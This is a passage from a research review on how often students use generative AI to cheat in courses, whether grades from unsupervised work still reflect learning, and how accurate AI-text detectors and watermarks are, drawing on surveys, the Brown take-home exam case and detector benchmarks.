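| Answering weekly tests | 2.8% | 5.3% |

Only 12 people in the two courses said they had used AI to answer the tests. The true number is probably higher. Lepp matched the replies to each person's course record, so learners who had ignored the advice to work alone had some reason not to admit it. Debugging is also a vague category. One learner may ask the AI why a loop never ends and then fix it, while another pastes in a broken program and submits whatever the AI returns. Both would tick "debugging", although the second submitted AI-written code.

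AI use differed between the two courses but did not vary measurably with age, sex, education or earlier programming experience. In the longer course, 18.7% of respondents used AI weekly or almost weekly, compared with 10.2% in the shorter one. The longer course had harder topics and twice as many assignments each week, and Lepp could not separate the effects of those differences.

The Estonian replies also cast some doubt on the Internet of Things study. Among AI users, 88.7% in the shorter course and 82.0% in the longer one reported using ChatGPT, and only a few mentioned DeepSeek or Grok. Nurmi and colleagues, working from the text alone, concluded that learners used DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok most. The learners were different people and may have had different habits, but matching an answer to the nearest LLM also may not reliably identify the one that wrote it.

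### An indirect question about cheating

The largest survey asked about cheating itself, and more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the United States answered it in spring 2024. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published the results in *Science* in May 2026. In an interview with Kapoor for the university's news service, Chirikov said that about two-thirds had used generative AI, and that at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. That is at least 6% of all respondents.

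The University of Pittsburgh took part in the 2024 round of the same survey and published the wording in its *Artificial Intelligence Preliminary Report* (2025). One question was "During this academic year, how often have you used such tools?" Another gave students three statements, including one that they had heard classmates mention using ChatGPT for assignments, and told them to report "how many — but not which" were true.

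This wording matches a technique called a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without anyone knowing that they have. Normally a random half of the respondents see a short list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. The estimate is then simple:

share admitting the behaviour = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

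If the averages were 1.49 and 1.40, for example, 9% of students would have done the sensitive act, and no single answer would identify any of them. The technique helps only with students who know they broke a rule. Chirikov called the figures conservative partly because students "still had to recognize when their use was not allowed".

The Pittsburgh report also gives figures for 11 comparable universities, where 16% of AI users had used it to draft responses to written assignments and 22% had used it to revise them. Both figures are higher than the 9%, as one would expect if some drafting was allowed and some students did not regard the rest as cheating. Cheating rose with use, from 7% of monthly AI users to 26% of daily users. Chirikov noted that frequent use might lead students to cheat, or that students inclined to cheat might use AI more often.

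The surveys are weakest in who replied, since only 11% of invited students at Pittsburgh took part. The respondents were also mostly campus students at selective universities, answering in a year that Chirikov described as feeling like "a past life already".

### Students in online credit courses

Few surveys cover online students specifically. *Online Students' Perceptions of Generative AI* (Dello Stritto, Underhill and Aguiar, 2024) surveyed 669 people who had taken at least one online course at Oregon State University in autumn 2023. Only those who had heard of generative AI tools were asked whether they had used them in those courses. Of the 541 who answered, 37.5% had, 59.5% had not, and the rest were unsure. If everyone else surveyed counts as a non-user, the share of users falls to about 30%.

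When the researchers asked users "How did you use generative AI tools", 66% chose brainstorming or generating ideas, code or content, and 62% chose having difficult concepts explained. Generating "content" might mean a list of possible topics or a finished assignment. The list had no option for handing in AI-written text, so the survey is a poor guide to how many did. Among AI users, 48% of main-campus students used it weekly in their online courses, against 34% of students who studied entirely online. The campus students were on average ten years younger, which may explain the difference.

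About three-quarters of undergraduates in the survey had at least one online instructor who banned AI entirely, and many said that some of their courses did not address it. The same request to a chatbot could therefore be allowed in one of a student's courses and count as misconduct in another.

These figures are three years old. In BestColleges' *6 in 10 Online Students Report Using AI, Survey Finds* (2025), 60% of 1,000 online students reported using AI, up from 58% the year before. BestColleges is a commercial website, and its figure covers reported use of AI tools, not specifically use in an online course during one term, so the difference from Oregon State's figure does not measure growth.

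### What students say about each other

People tend to be more forthcoming about others' misuse of AI than about their own. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College and 1,003 college students across the United States between June and September 2026. Students reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. According to Whitford's (2026) summary of the pattern, *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, a minority admitted to having AI write essays, solve problem sets or summarise assigned reading, and most knew peers who did.

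Most students can truthfully say they know someone who submits AI-written essays even if few students do it themselves. Suppose that one student in ten has AI write essays, and that every student knows the habits of 20 others. The chance of knowing at least one such student is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The share of students who know someone who does this is therefore a very weak guide to how many do it.

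Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon counted uses of AI that may damage learning, and these are not always cheating. Copying an answer without thinking about it damages learning whether or not the instructor permits it. Their count of potentially harmful uses also includes summarising the week's reading with AI, even in a course where nobody has forbidden it.

### Comparing like with like

Some of the percentages above are shares of AI users and others are shares of all respondents. The next table gives them all as shares of everyone who answered or whose work the researchers examined.

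| Source | What the researchers counted | Share of all learners |
|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | Any AI help with assessed work, ever | 94% |
| Lepp | Any AI use during the course | 76% and 82% |
| Kapoor | Any AI use during the academic year | about 67% |
| *Measuring Students’ Use of AI in Short Answer Questions* | A chatbot answered at least one question | 36% |
| Dello Stritto and colleagues | Any AI use in that term's online courses | about 30% |
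| Stephenson and Armstrong | AI text included directly in assessed work, ever | 12% |
| Lepp | AI used to generate code solutions | 9% and 10% |
| Kapoor | Cheating with AI | at least 6% |
| Lepp | AI used to answer weekly tests | 2% and 4% |

On this basis, the rates at which students admit to submitting AI work or cheating are fairly close, from 2% to 12%, even though they come from different countries and kinds of course. The 36% figure is much higher, and it is the only one that does not rely on students' admissions. It came from a few dozen students, too small a sample to conclude that the national rate is three times the admitted one. But the older surveys of online exams probably understated cheating too.

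About four in five people who registered for the Estonian MOOCs answered Lepp's questionnaire, an unusually high response rate that makes those figures more credible. However, learners who have an AI agent take a whole course for them have little reason to fill in a questionnaire afterwards. None of the questions in the table mentioned agents, so the surveys cannot show how common this has become.

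### Why learners hand the work over

In the British poll, mostly practical reasons made students more likely to use AI for their studies. They wanted to improve the quality of their work (47%), save time (45%) and get instant support (38%). Only 19% thought they learned more with AI than without it, and 14% cited other students' use. These reasons apply to any use of AI for study, including uses that instructors would welcome.

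Chirikov suggested that students cheat because they are under pressure and AI makes it easy. Students at selective universities compete for internships and graduate places that depend heavily on grades, and the cost of a degree pushes them to finish quickly. AI can reduce an all-night assignment to half an hour's work. This was his interpretation, as the survey measured behaviour, not motives. Many students in Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's survey felt pressure to use AI on graded take-home work to keep up, which suggests that some use it because they believe everyone else does.

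Research on bought essays found similar motives before ChatGPT existed. Oregon State University's blog for course designers describes a 2019 study by Amigud and Lancaster of the reasons students gave when they asked contract cheating services for help. Some lacked the ability, some had lost the will to continue, and others were ill, had put the work off or had no time. One wrote, "I work so I don't have time." Lack of time is likely to be common among online students, many of whom have jobs and children. The blog concludes that students don't begin a course intending to cheat, but the study doesn't establish this, because the requests show only how students felt when they asked.

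In the British poll, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. Only 20% said they would learn more without it.

### Free courses, credit and paid certificates

Little research has examined whether learners cheat more when a course carries credit, or when they have paid for the certificate. Neither Leppänen and colleagues nor Lepp compared learners who wanted credit with learners who did not.

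AI-written work could be either more or less common in free courses than in degree courses. Leppänen and colleagues suspected that a free MOOC might be more open to this kind of dishonesty than a course within a degree, and noted that degree programmes are better placed to use supervised exams. Learners in a free course also risk little if they are caught. But someone taking a free course out of curiosity gains nothing from having an LLM write the essays, while a student working for credit has a reason to submit something even in a week when they have no time to do the work.

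Two findings provide indirect evidence on this. In Lepp's shorter course, people who did not use AI completed an average of 2.09 of the six optional exercises, compared with 0.96 for those who did. This may be because people who are there to learn rely on AI less, but the difference almost disappeared in the longer course. On edX, holding many certificates was linked to copying from a second account, which suggests that some people were there for the certificate itself.

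MOOC platforms could use their records of who paid and when each essay arrived to investigate whether the certificate leads learners to submit AI-written work. If the jump in essay length after early 2023 was larger among paying learners than among those who took the same course for free, that would be evidence that it does. But people who pay may also differ from people who don't in ways unrelated to the certificate. A course that began to charge or offer credit partway through would allow a better test, because researchers could compare essays from just before and just after the change.

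## Do grades from unsupervised work still show what a learner knows?

A grade is useful to the extent that it supports the conclusions people draw from it, a quality testing specialists call validity. For example, a university that lets someone into second-year calculus based on their grade concludes that they learned first-year calculus. Grades can lose validity even when no one breaks a rule. If a course allows AI on homework, a learner may honestly earn a perfect mark that is still weak evidence of what they can do alone.

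Suppose a course gives equal weight to homework and one supervised exam:

| | Homework | Supervised exam | Course grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 98 | 55 | 76.5 |
| Learner B | 75 | 78 | 76.5 |

Both learners have the same course grade, but Learner B scored 23 points higher on the exam, which was the only supervised work. Very high homework marks also guarantee a high minimum grade. Learner A has 49 points out of 100 before the exam, so if the pass mark is 60, an exam score of 22 is enough to pass.

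The gap does not prove that Learner A cheated, because some people work carefully at home but freeze in an exam hall, and one exam is an imperfect measure of anyone. It is more useful to check whether unsupervised marks still rise and fall with supervised ones across many learners.

### Unsupervised scores before ChatGPT

Unsupervised scores were already higher than supervised ones before students had LLMs. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reviews the earlier research. Dendir and Maxwell studied 648 students in two online courses that added webcam proctoring and otherwise stayed much the same. With the webcam, average exam scores were 18.6 percentage points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. Much of the drop is probably because the webcam deterred cheating, but the two groups took the courses in different terms,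 and some students may have done worse because they were being recorded.

Steger and colleagues pooled 49 studies of ability tests, with more than 100,000 test takers, and found a much smaller advantage: scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher on unsupervised tests. On an exam where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points, that would be 3 points. The advantage was largest on tasks whose answers are easy to look up.

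A higher average on unsupervised tests need not do much harm to validity. If everyone gains five points at home, the best learners still score highest. A better guide to validity is the correlation between supervised and unsupervised scores, which runs from 1 (they move together perfectly) through 0 (they are unrelated) to −1 (they move in opposite directions). In the few studies where Steger and colleagues could compare the same people's supervised and unsupervised scores, the correlation was 0.58. Chan and Ahn found 0.59 in their spring 2020 study and concluded that cheating was "either not widespread or ineffective at boosting scores".

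Newton disputed that conclusion. In the study's supplementary results, unsupervised scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher than supervised ones, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. Cheating may well have raised scores without much changing how students ranked. Even so, a correlation of 0.59 means one set of scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.59² ≈ 0.35), so an unsupervised exam was a rough guide even then.

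### A take-home midterm at Brown

The best-known comparison since ChatGPT's release comes from a campus course at Brown University, although its midterm worked much like an unsupervised online exam. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, set the first take-home exam of his 34 years at Brown. He wanted to spare students the stress of a classroom after a campus shooting the previous December. Students had eleven hours for an exam designed to take two, and they promised not to use books or notes. Enrolment in the course, usually about 30, rose to 86.

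Serrano's midterm averaged 96, and about 40 students scored 100, although he had made it harder than usual. Earlier averages had ranged from the 60s to the 80s, according to *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026). When his graders put the questions into ChatGPT, it answered one of them with a convoluted proof by contradiction where a short direct proof would do. Dozens of students' papers contained the same argument. *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (Brown Daily Herald, 2026) adds that students who often studied together had handed in "absolutely identical" papers and lost marks on the same questions.

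Serrano then announced that the final would be in person and that the midterm would count only if the two sets of grades roughly matched. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more did not turn up for the final. These are the scores of the 59 who finished:

| | Take-home midterm | Supervised final |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.7 | 48.8 |
| Averages in earlier years | 60s to 80s | never below 65 |
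| Students with 100 | 23 | 0 |
| Students below 40 | 0 | 19 |
| Students with 0 | 0 | 3 |

Serrano cancelled the midterm, made the final worth 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40, according to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*. He concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

### What the Brown scores can prove

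Scores might have fallen for reasons other than cheating. Students had far more time at home and were probably less anxious there. The final may have been harder, the larger class may have included weaker students, and a student who had already scored 100 could not improve.

The size of the fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change in what an exam tests can have nearly as large an effect with no AI involved. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) describes three linear algebra classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China that averaged between 81.5 and 86.7 on a supervised midterm. The same classes averaged between 48.7 and 51.2 on a supervised final that emphasised concepts over computation.

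Topaz and Bahl looked instead at whether the students kept their places relative to one another. They wrote each student's two scores as:

midterm = θ + B + e₁

final = θ − D − A + e₂

Here θ is the student's command of the material, B is the bonus from working at home, D is the extra difficulty of the final, and A is the marks lost to exam stress. The two e terms stand for luck on the day. B, D and A are the same for everyone, so students who did well on the midterm should still tend to do well on the final, however hard it was.

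The researchers assumed that the standard deviation in scores was 12 points from command of the material and 7 from luck. The correlation between the exams would then be 12² / (12² + 7²), or about 0.75. The cap of 100 and the loss of so many high scorers would reduce this to between 0.4 and 0.7. In the actual class the correlation was 0.06, and one student gained four points while another lost 100.

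With only 59 students, a correlation might be near zero by chance. To check, Topaz and Bahl shuffled the final scores among the students many times, which breaks any real link, and found that the true pairing looked no different from the shuffled ones. The same test would have detected a link of the expected strength more than 90% of the time. They also simulated classes in which the final was just hard enough to reproduce both averages. These classes rarely resembled the real one unless the exams were very unreliable. In the Wenzhou-Kean classes, by contrast, scores on the two exams correlated at between 0.26 and 0.58, despite the large fall.

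So a harder final alone doesn't explain the Brown results well. A final that tested largely different knowledge would explain them better, because it would also break the link between scores on the two exams. The scores can't show whether that happened, and nobody has published a question-by-question comparison of the exams. Topaz and Bahl decline to estimate how many students cheated. They have no individual scores for the 27 who left, most of whom had reportedly earned 100.

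The repeated proof is stronger evidence of AI use than the scores are, but only for the students who wrote it. The identical papers suggest that students worked together, with or without AI. After Serrano went public, the university's committee on academic conduct asked for a separate complaint against each student, along with the exam papers. A class-wide pattern cannot support a complaint against an individual student, but it was reason enough for Serrano to stop counting the midterm.

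### Does homework still predict exam results?

Other economists at Brown told the student newspaper about a similar split in their courses. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson saw "perfect performance" on homework and "poor performance" on tests. Sylvia Kuo, who has kept the content of her exams roughly the same for more than a decade, said scores had fallen in the past year.

Wang and colleagues compared homework and exam grades in 11 mathematics classes in 2025. Each course had one instructor, most classes used an online homework system, and all exams were supervised.

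| Course (number of classes) | Average homework mark | Average final exam mark | Correlation of homework with final | Correlation of midterm with final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Calculus (2) | 97–99 | 73–76 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Linear Algebra, spring (4) | 94–100 | 58–79 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Linear Algebra, autumn (3) | 91–100 | 49–51 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.58 |
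| Calculus III (2) | 97–99 | 53–57 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

In nine of the 11 classes, the midterm predicted the final better than months of homework did. The online system gave each student different numbers, as the more secure edX courses had, but homework marks were still close to 100. Handwritten homework did no better, since students can copy out an AI's steps.

The negative correlation in one linear algebra class is weak evidence that diligent users of AI did worst on the exam, though the researchers treat it as a "smoking gun". Linear algebra classes had 25 to 30 students, and a correlation of −0.18 in so small a group is compatible with no relationship at all. The study also has no marks from before 2022. Homework marks have long been generous, and when nearly everyone scores in the high nineties, the marks vary too little to predict much. Homework was a weak guide to exam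 results in most of these classes in 2025, but the study cannot show that AI was the cause.

*Argus* (2026) covers periods before and after ChatGPT's arrival, but it doesn't track homework marks. It describes a system that gives each student's homework an "H-score" for signs that an LLM wrote it, and compares these scores with exam results semester by semester.

- In spring 2020, the correlation was 0.16, so students with higher H-scores did very slightly better in exams. LLMs of this kind were not in students' hands, so the scores must have reflected something else, perhaps a neat style of writing.
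- In spring 2022 and spring 2023, it was close to zero.
- In spring 2026, it was about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final.

Students whose homework looked most like an LLM's now do noticeably worse when they work alone. Either relying on AI left them less prepared, or weaker students relied on it more. Either way, an instructor who gives full marks to polished homework will overrate some of the students who know least. The differences are modest at the low end of the H-score scale, where students averaging 0 to 4 earned 73.6% in exams and those averaging 5 to 9 earned 68.7%.

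There is also some evidence that grades still reflect what learners know. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) examined grades at one American university before and after ChatGPT's release. Students with higher scores on the SAT or ACT, the American admissions tests, usually earn higher grades. If AI lets weaker students do as well as stronger ones, that link should have weakened after the release, especially in courses whose work AI does well. The researchers could not detect any weakening.

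This is a good reason not to dismiss university grades altogether, but it is only indirect evidence about homework. A course grade usually combines unsupervised work with exams, and instructors may have given exams more weight since 2022. The link would also survive if AI raised everyone's marks by a similar amount, but employers could then learn less from grades about what students can do. The university stopped requiring test scores in 2020, and students who withheld them earned lower grades in their first term. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only the students who had entered by autumn 2020. Few of those students had ChatGPT for much of their degree.

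A clearer answer for online courses would need data from one course that kept the same quizzes and the same supervised exam from about 2019 to 2026, which none of these studies has.

### Grading homework for completion at Berkeley

Some instructors have changed their grading without waiting for better evidence. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, now gives credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not the answers are right, and relies mainly on in-person exams without electronic devices. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that he thinks marking for correctness rewards students for using AI and "penalizes students for honesty". This seems to be what happened in the example above, where Learner B earned 75 by working alone while Learner A turned in a 98.

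Borcherds also told reporters that "online exams are now a waste of time", according to Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating*. His evidence is that average scores rise "a lot" when an exam is online, but he gave no figures and can't tell which students use AI. The rise fits the pattern in Dendir and Maxwell's courses, but in their study unsupervised exams produced higher scores before students had AI, so a rise alone does not measure AI use.

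Credit for completion puts the two learners back in the right order. If both hand in everything and receive 100 for it, Learner A finishes on 77.5 and Learner B on 89. It also makes passing slightly easier, because with a pass mark of 60, a learner who submits every assignment now needs only 20 in the exam. In an online course, an AI agent could submit the assignments. Borcherds concedes that his method is "not a very good system" and says he has nothing better for now.

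Serrano has gone further, no longer counting homework toward grades or giving take-home exams. Topaz and Bahl note that the number of take-home finals at Princeton University fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. These instructors and universities can test students in person, but fully online courses often can't, so the choice is harder for them.

### Learning is a separate question

Whether AI makes grades less trustworthy is a different question from whether it makes students learn less, although the same habits may cause both problems. A student who learned a great deal can still receive a misleading grade, and a valid exam can show that a class learned very little.

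The largest body of online evidence on learning comes from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's mathematics platform for schools and colleges. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), who work for the company, analysed ten years of records covering 3.2 million learning interactions. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on the word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders.

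Comparing the two kinds of problem makes a general decline in effort an unlikely cause. The researchers also examined placement tests and concluded that students were building less knowledge, which counts against the possibility that they worked faster because AI explains things well. Because the results concern practice that students do alone on a screen, they are more relevant to asynchronous courses than results from lecture halls.

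Randomised trials can show more directly how AI affects learning, because chance decides who gets it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes one run at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The university had built an AI tutor into its learning management system. The tool drew its answers from materials the instructor selected, and the instructor could set it to explain directly or to act as a tutor. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost wanted evidence before giving it to all 40,000 students. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, 15 of whom were randomly assigned to add the tutor to their courses.

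Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a comparison between sections of the same course, or nearly four points where the standard deviation is ten. It did not improve homework scores. Participation on the course site, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and students were active on fewer days. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend college. Students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

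Some of the lower grades may reflect missing work, since a student who skips a quiz loses the marks for it. Thirty instructors is also a fairly small number, and differences between them could have affected the result. But the trial gives little support to the hope that adding an approved tutor to a course will make students work harder on the rest of it.

The trial did not measure cheating. Students had permission to use the tutor, and the researchers recorded grades and activity but not who wrote the submitted work. Students in both groups could also open ChatGPT in another window, so the comparison shows the effect of adding one more tool. Because a course grade can include unsupervised assignments, the 0.37 standard deviation fall in grades is not a pure measure of learning.

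Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a positive effect in a much shorter exercise. Undergraduates in a supervised room studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, and some were randomly assigned to have access to ordinary AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Students allowed to use AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they reported enjoying the learning more.

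Like the Maryland trial, this experiment did not measure cheating, because the researchers had authorised the AI and supervised its use. They judged learning by the later tests. The gains lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But an instructor who received only the finished essays could easily give both groups the same mark.

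## How accurate are AI detectors?

Because an LLM produces new sentences each time, an AI detector must rely on the writing alone. Unlike text-matching software, it can't give an instructor a source to compare with the essay.

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing, and they catch nearly all unedited chatbot text. They do much worse on text that a person and an LLM wrote together, on short answers, and sometimes on the output of a new LLM, all of which are common in online courses.

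### From text to score

The simplest detectors measure how predictable the words are. An LLM writes by picking words that are likely to come next, so its writing tends to look unsurprising to another LLM. The detector runs the text through an LLM of its own, which gives every word a probability p based on the words before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities of all n words into one number:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ]

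If an LLM assigns the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the phrase's perplexity is 2.8, as if the LLM were choosing among roughly three equally likely words each time. Replacing the third word with one whose probability is 0.02 raises the perplexity to 6.3. Low perplexity across a whole essay suggests that an LLM wrote it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the same calculation under the name log-likelihood and calls it the simplest method of detection. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much the text's predictability varies from one part to another.

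Low perplexity shows only that a text is predictable, and people also write predictable text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the extreme example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whether a person or an AI writes it.

Most commercial detectors now use a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell human writing from AI writing. The developer collects texts that people certainly wrote, usually from before ChatGPT, and has an LLM write a counterpart to each on the same subject. Without this pairing, the classifier could learn to distinguish subjects instead, for example by flagging history if all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were history essays. The developer then adjusts the classifier until it can tell the two texts in each pair apart, and tests it on texts it has not seen.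 Pangram also looks for human texts that resemble AI writing and retrains the classifier on them, a step often called hard-negative mining.

Outsiders cannot always tell which method a company uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026, describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes it as a neural classifier. GPTZero keeps its software private and may have changed its method.

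According to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities*, the company's software splits a paper into segments of a few hundred words and scores each sentence from 0 to 1. The segments overlap so that each sentence is scored in context. The instructor then sees the percentage of the paper that the software attributes to an LLM. Instructors can easily misread a result of 40% as a 40% chance that the student cheated.

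### From score to verdict

A score becomes a verdict when somebody sets a threshold, τ, and the detector flags every text that scores τ or more. Two rates describe how well this works:

false positive rate = human-written texts flagged ÷ all human-written texts

detection rate = AI-written texts flagged ÷ all AI-written texts

Raising the detection threshold τ flags fewer innocent writers but lets more AI text through. A company can therefore promise almost any false positive rate if it is willing to miss enough AI writing, and a tool that never flagged anything would have a false positive rate of zero.

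Many tests report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Accuracy depends on how much of the test material is AI-written, so the figure is hard to apply to a real class. A tool with high accuracy can also still flag a lot of honest work.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its LLM's choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the LLM picks more often from one half, called the favoured half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software with the key can count the favoured words. A 200-word passage written by a person will usually contain between 86 and 114 of them, so a count of 140 is too high to put down to chance.

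Google adds a watermark called SynthID to text from its Gemini chatbot. Course staff can't rely on watermarks, because only some companies add them, and text without one could still be AI-generated. The instructor also needs the right company's key or checking tool. Short answers contain too few words for a reliable check. In a 40-word answer, the same proportion would be 28 favoured words, and just under 1% of human answers would reach that by luck. Where there is only one sensible way to finish a line, as in much program code, the LLM can't choose favoured words over others.

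### The first tools, 2023

OpenAI released its own classifier in January 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, it identified 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. At those rates, it would classify 58.5% of texts correctly if half were AI-written, compared with 50% for random guessing. If an LLM had written one essay in ten, it would classify 84.5% correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 90%. In the 32-course study at Abu Dhabi, the classifier identified about half of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

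*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) compared 12 publicly available tools, along with Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. The test texts included human writing, human writing machine-translated into English, and ChatGPT text, both unedited and altered. None of the 14 tools reached 80% accuracy and only five passed 70%, though Turnitin reached 81% under a different scoring method. The tools tended to classify text as human-written, so they missed AI writing more often than they flagged human writing. Rewriting AI text lowers detection rates, as later tests have confirmed. Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable", which was a fair verdict on the products of early 2023 but does not describe the best ones now.

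Turnitin launched its detector in April 2023 and has said ever since that its false positive rate is below 1%. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, applies that figure only to whole documents in which the software finds at least 20% AI writing, so an essay written without AI that scores 12% does not count as a false positive. After noticing that low scores were wrong more often, Turnitin began marking them with an asterisk in May 2023, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). It also raised the minimum length of a submission from 150 words to 300. It now shows no figure for scores between 1% and 19%.

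Chechitelli also gives a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, explained as the chance that a sentence highlighted as AI-written is really human. Unlike the false positive rate defined above, this is a share of the flagged sentences, so it depends on how much AI writing there was to find. Of the wrongly flagged sentences, 54% are right next to real AI writing, so the software often finds roughly the right place in a mixed essay but misjudges where the AI writing starts or stops.

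Turnitin has estimated that its detector misses about 15% of AI writing. Course staff can't check the company's figure without a set of papers whose authorship they know for certain.

### Text straight from a chatbot, 2025–26

Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a much larger test at the University of Chicago, reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 (novel excerpts, news, blogs, résumés, and Amazon and restaurant reviews) and had four LLMs each write a counterpart to every passage. Average lengths ranged from about 80 words for the Amazon reviews to nearly 1,000 for the novels. The next table gives the error rates of the three commercial detectors at a threshold of 0.5.

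| Detector | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 passages missed | Claude Opus 4 passages missed | Claude Sonnet 4 passages missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |

Originality.ai's weak results come largely from the threshold. Its scores separated human from AI text, but many AI passages scored below 0.5. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, the detector missed less than 5% of the AI passages in every genre. The best threshold for novels was 0.0032. An instructor would have needed a few hundred labelled novels to find that threshold, and would need a few hundred labelled essays to find the best one for a course.

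The fourth detector was RoBERTa, a free classifier that researchers trained on the output of a much older LLM. Even with thresholds chosen to suit it, it flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages as AI-generated, depending on the genre. An instructor who pastes an essay into the first free detector they find may be using a tool more like RoBERTa than Pangram.

These results are good evidence that commercial detectors improved a lot after 2023, but weaker evidence of how well they work on coursework. The collection contained no student writing, and half of it was old novels, a few of which have no full stops. These novels are probably easier to distinguish from an LLM's tidy prose than a first-year essay would be.

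Epoch AI tested newer detectors, in the versions on sale in June 2026, on text from newer LLMs. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before ChatGPT by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another 297 passages from simple requests. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. Pangram caught all 297 AI passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. When the LLMs were told to imitate a particular author's style, each tool missed between 10% and 18% of the passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

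Finding no false positives in 495 passages is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and perhaps a little more here, since five passages by the same author are not five independent tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives for Pangram and GPTZero, but it tested only 200 human texts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Originality.ai performed differently in the two large tests. In Jabarian and Imas's Chicago test, it flagged almost nobody and missed a lot of AI text. In Epoch AI's test, it caught nearly all the AI text but flagged one passage in 25 by mistake. These results do not conflict, because Jabarian and Imas set the threshold themselves, Epoch AI used the product's default verdict, and the two tests used different versions. A published error rate applies to one version at one setting, so a course designer reading a favourable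 review has to check both.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found similar results when it tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. Counting "mixed" as well raised the rates, and including GPTZero's less confident verdicts too made its rate about ten times as high. The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had submitted several essays.

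The same arithmetic applies to an online course with weekly written work. If the false positive rate for each piece is f and the errors are independent, the chance that an honest learner is flagged at least once in k pieces is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Over 20 pieces, that chance is about 18% if f is 1% and about 2% if f is 0.1%. Real errors are probably not independent, since someone whose style sets off the detector once may well set it off every week.

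### When a person and an LLM both wrote it

Detectors perform poorly on text that mixes human and AI writing, and most learners who use AI don't hand in a chatbot's answer unchanged. They may paste one AI-written paragraph into their own essay, or write a draft and have an LLM tidy it up.

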